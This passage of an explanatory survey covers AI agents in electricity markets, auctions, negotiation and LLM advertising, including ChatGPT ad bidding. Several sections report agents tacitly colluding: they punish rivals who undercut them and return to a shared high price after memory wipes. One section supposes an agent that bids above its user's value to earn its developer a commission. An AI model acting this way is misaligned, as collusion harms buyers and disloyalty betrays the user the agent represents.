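Enforcers will find quiet coordination harder to prove. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) simulated several markets with high prices and tested whether agents punished rivals who undercut them. Agents did so in some markets but not in another, where prices were high because network limits left generators with little competition. Prices alone would not have been enough to tell these cases apart.

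### Simulated marketplaces and negotiation

Researchers have also built whole markets for agents. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), some agents search, negotiate and pay for consumers, while others represent businesses. The paper assumes that each agent is loyal, so users lose welfare only through agents' mistakes. One common mistake was accepting the first reasonable proposal, which rewards a business for answering quickly instead of making a better offer.

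*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* considers a market where AI agents bid for the right to answer a user's prompt. An agent's value is the reward it expects for its answer minus the cost of producing it. First-price auctions guarantee 63 percent of maximum welfare when values may be correlated, and the guarantee improves if several agents are good at the same tasks.

If the second-best agent always values the prompt at half the average highest value or more, competition keeps the winning bid, and therefore welfare, at 50 percent of the maximum or higher. The usual argument guarantees 63 percent of the other half, for a total of 82 percent. If each agent's value instead reaches 90 percent of the average highest value, but only nine times in ten, the guarantee is 63 percent with two such agents, 74 percent with four, and 84 percent with sixteen. A platform with too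 few strong bidders can enter its own model, which works like a reserve price. These guarantees apply to equilibria of a single auction, so they do not cover bidders who learn to hold back over many auctions.

Agents find negotiation harder than a simple auction. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, asked two agents to divide 100 units each of two goods. One agent valued the first good at 2 a unit and the second at 1, and the other had the opposite values. The total value is 400 if each agent gets all of the good it prefers, and 300 if they split both goods equally. With free conversation, two Llama models reached deals worth about 75 percent of the maximum, no better than the equal split. With a fixed format for offers, every negotiation ended in agreement, and the value rose to 84 percent for the stronger model but hardly at all for the weaker one.

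The same models then bid in a second-price auction with values of 40, 65 and 90. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials when it held the highest value. Llama 3.1 8B bid 90 only once and otherwise bid from 75 to 100. All these bids won at a price of 65, so a platform that checked only the winner would have missed the difference.

In a third test, three agents had to agree on how to divide five tasks, and they succeeded in 1 of 24 attempts. Albayaydh and Zhao attribute the low success rate partly to a strict message format and a rule that all three agents agree within six rounds, so the result is weak evidence about what agents can do under better rules.

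### Assumptions that need another look

Auction theory treats the bidder and the person who wants the item as one. An AI agent may instead favour the company that built it. For example, if its developer earns a commission on every purchase, the agent has a reason to bid above its user's value. The auctioneer cannot see that value, but a platform can test agents before admitting them. *BazaarBench* (2026) is a possible model for such a test. In it, 100 agents trade second-hand goods for 30 simulated days, with a maximum price for buying and a minimum for selling, and six kinds of safety failure can be identified from the platform's records. Albayaydh and Zhao propose software that checks each message against the rules before delivery. The software made outcomes less variable in their bargaining test, but it could miss a bid that obeys every rule and still favours the developer over the user.

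Even a loyal agent may not know what the item is worth to its user. The experiments above mostly give the agent an exact value, but a real user might ask for a good camera under $500. If the camera is worth $350 to her and the agent treats her limit as her value, it may win a second-price auction at $420 and leave her $70 worse off. No payment rule can correct this, but a posted price or an ascending auction lets the agent ask her an easier question, such as whether she would pay $360. The clock experiments only partly support these formats, because they show that a clock reduces errors among agents that already know the value.

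Copying an AI agent costs almost nothing, which makes false-name bidding easier. Extra names can help a bidder in a VCG auction for several items, but not in a second-price auction for one item, where a second bid can only raise the price she pays. To deter false names in the VCG case, the designer can use core-selecting payments or require a verified identity and a deposit for each account. The support for these remedies comes from theory, not from experiments with AI agents. A seller who relies on extra bidders for revenue should count owners instead of accounts, since ten copies working for one firm add no competition.

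Agents with different owners may still behave alike if they run on the same model. Zhu and colleagues found that about 40 percent of the plans in their sealed second-price auctions exactly duplicated another plan by the same model with the same value and instructions. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), five sellers running on GPT-6-Luna asked the same price every hour in every session of a simulated market. In most sessions, trades took place close to the competitive price or below it, so identical prices do not prove collusion. But when the researchers wiped some sellers' memories, those sellers read the public trade record and returned to the old price.

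Agents with similar abilities therefore help the seller by competing closely in a single auction, but in a long series they also find it easier to settle on a common low bid. A designer can invite bidders that run on different models, publish less about past trades, and test the exact wording of the rules on every popular model. Testing the wording has the most direct support, because one rewording changed Claude Sonnet 5's behavior. Publishing less may also weaken competition, since Q-learning bidders became more competitive when they received more information.

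### Selling influence over generated text

A search page has a fixed list of ad positions to sell, but a language model writes its answer one token at a time. Dütting and co-authors proposed in 2023 that advertisers bid for influence over each token. Each advertiser supplies its own model and a bid, and the auction averages the models' probabilities for the next token, weighted by the bids.

Suppose an airline's model would write "flight" next with probability 0.8 and a hotel's model with probability 0.2. If the airline bids 2 and the hotel 1, the combined probability is 0.6. The auctioneer draws a random number between 0 and 1, say 0.5, and writes "flight" because 0.5 is below 0.6. With the same draw, the airline would have gotten this result with any bid of at least 1, so its price is based on 1, as in a second-price auction.

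A higher bid always moves the text towards what the advertiser prefers and costs more, but this guarantee is weaker than full truthfulness. The auction assumes that each advertiser's model honestly represents its preferences, and advertisers never report what a finished answer is worth to them, so the auction cannot guarantee maximum welfare. *Token-Level Advertising* (2026) instead bases payment on the whole answer. For each token, its algorithm draws one advertiser at random, writes the token that advertiser's model suggests, and then gives more weight to advertisers whose models made that token likely. Any finished text is as likely as if one advertiser, drawn at the start, had written all of it.

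Hajiaghayi and co-authors proposed selling larger pieces of the answer. Their auction retrieves an advertisement for each paragraph, or for the whole answer, with probability proportional to its bid times its relevance. If two advertisements are equally relevant and their bids are 3 and 1, the first appears 75 percent of the time. The chance of winning rises with the bid, so Myerson's payment formula makes honest bidding best. In this example, the first advertiser would pay about 0.64 on average. Welfare would average 2.5, compared with 3 if the higher bidder always won.

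Dubey and co-authors consider a summary that mentions several advertisers at once. An auction uses bids and predicted clicks to decide how much prominence each advertiser receives, and a language model writes the text to match. Bidding honestly is each advertiser's best strategy, and the result maximises welfare, as long as more prominence brings more clicks, the predictions are right and the model gives each advertiser its assigned prominence. The guarantee no longer holds if, for example, the model gives a sentence to an advertiser that paid for a word.

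Later designs combine the auction with generating the answer. *LLM-Auction* (2025) trains a language model to take bids as part of its input and write an answer that balances advertisers' value against the user's experience. It needs only one pass through the model and allocates more efficiently than earlier designs, but satisfies the key incentive properties only approximately. In *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026), advertisers pay for how many of the model's internal neurons the platform adjusts in their favour. The menu-based auction is exactly truthful and charges more for changes that would annoy the user. So far it works only for a single answer, not a conversation.

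### How OpenAI sells advertisements in ChatGPT

The commercial market looks much more like search advertising. OpenAI uses a language model to work out from several messages what a user wants, then runs an auction and shows the winners as sponsored placements (Osmundson, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, 2026). Advertisers therefore buy a placement, not influence over individual words. By October, the system was open to advertisers in 63 countries and offered bidding per click or per thousand views (Torossian, *Ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). Advertisers can also ask for clicks that are likely to lead to a sale, though they still pay per click (AdNews, *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT Ads*, 2026).

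In November OpenAI began replacing advertisers' maximum bids and maximum costs per click with average cost targets (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Ads Is Replacing Max Bid & Max CPC With Cost Targets*). It had emailed the affected advertisers that the change was due on 9 November (Schwartz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT Ads Bidding Options*). An advertiser with a $4 maximum never pays $6 for a click, but with an average target of $4, the software can buy one click for $2 and another for $6. Automated bidders with return targets behave the same way, so the same loss of welfare can follow.

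Advertisers are still finding out what clicks on ChatGPT ads are worth. *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports prices from $3 to $22 a click, with no official benchmarks to explain the gap. *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* (Rijo, 2026) calculates that a ChatGPT click would have to cost about $0.26 to give the same return as a Google click, while one known account paid $1.72. A single account is weak evidence of the average price. But an advertiser that pays $1.72 for a visit worth $0.89 in sales must expect later purchases, be paying to learn, or not yet know what a click is worth to it.
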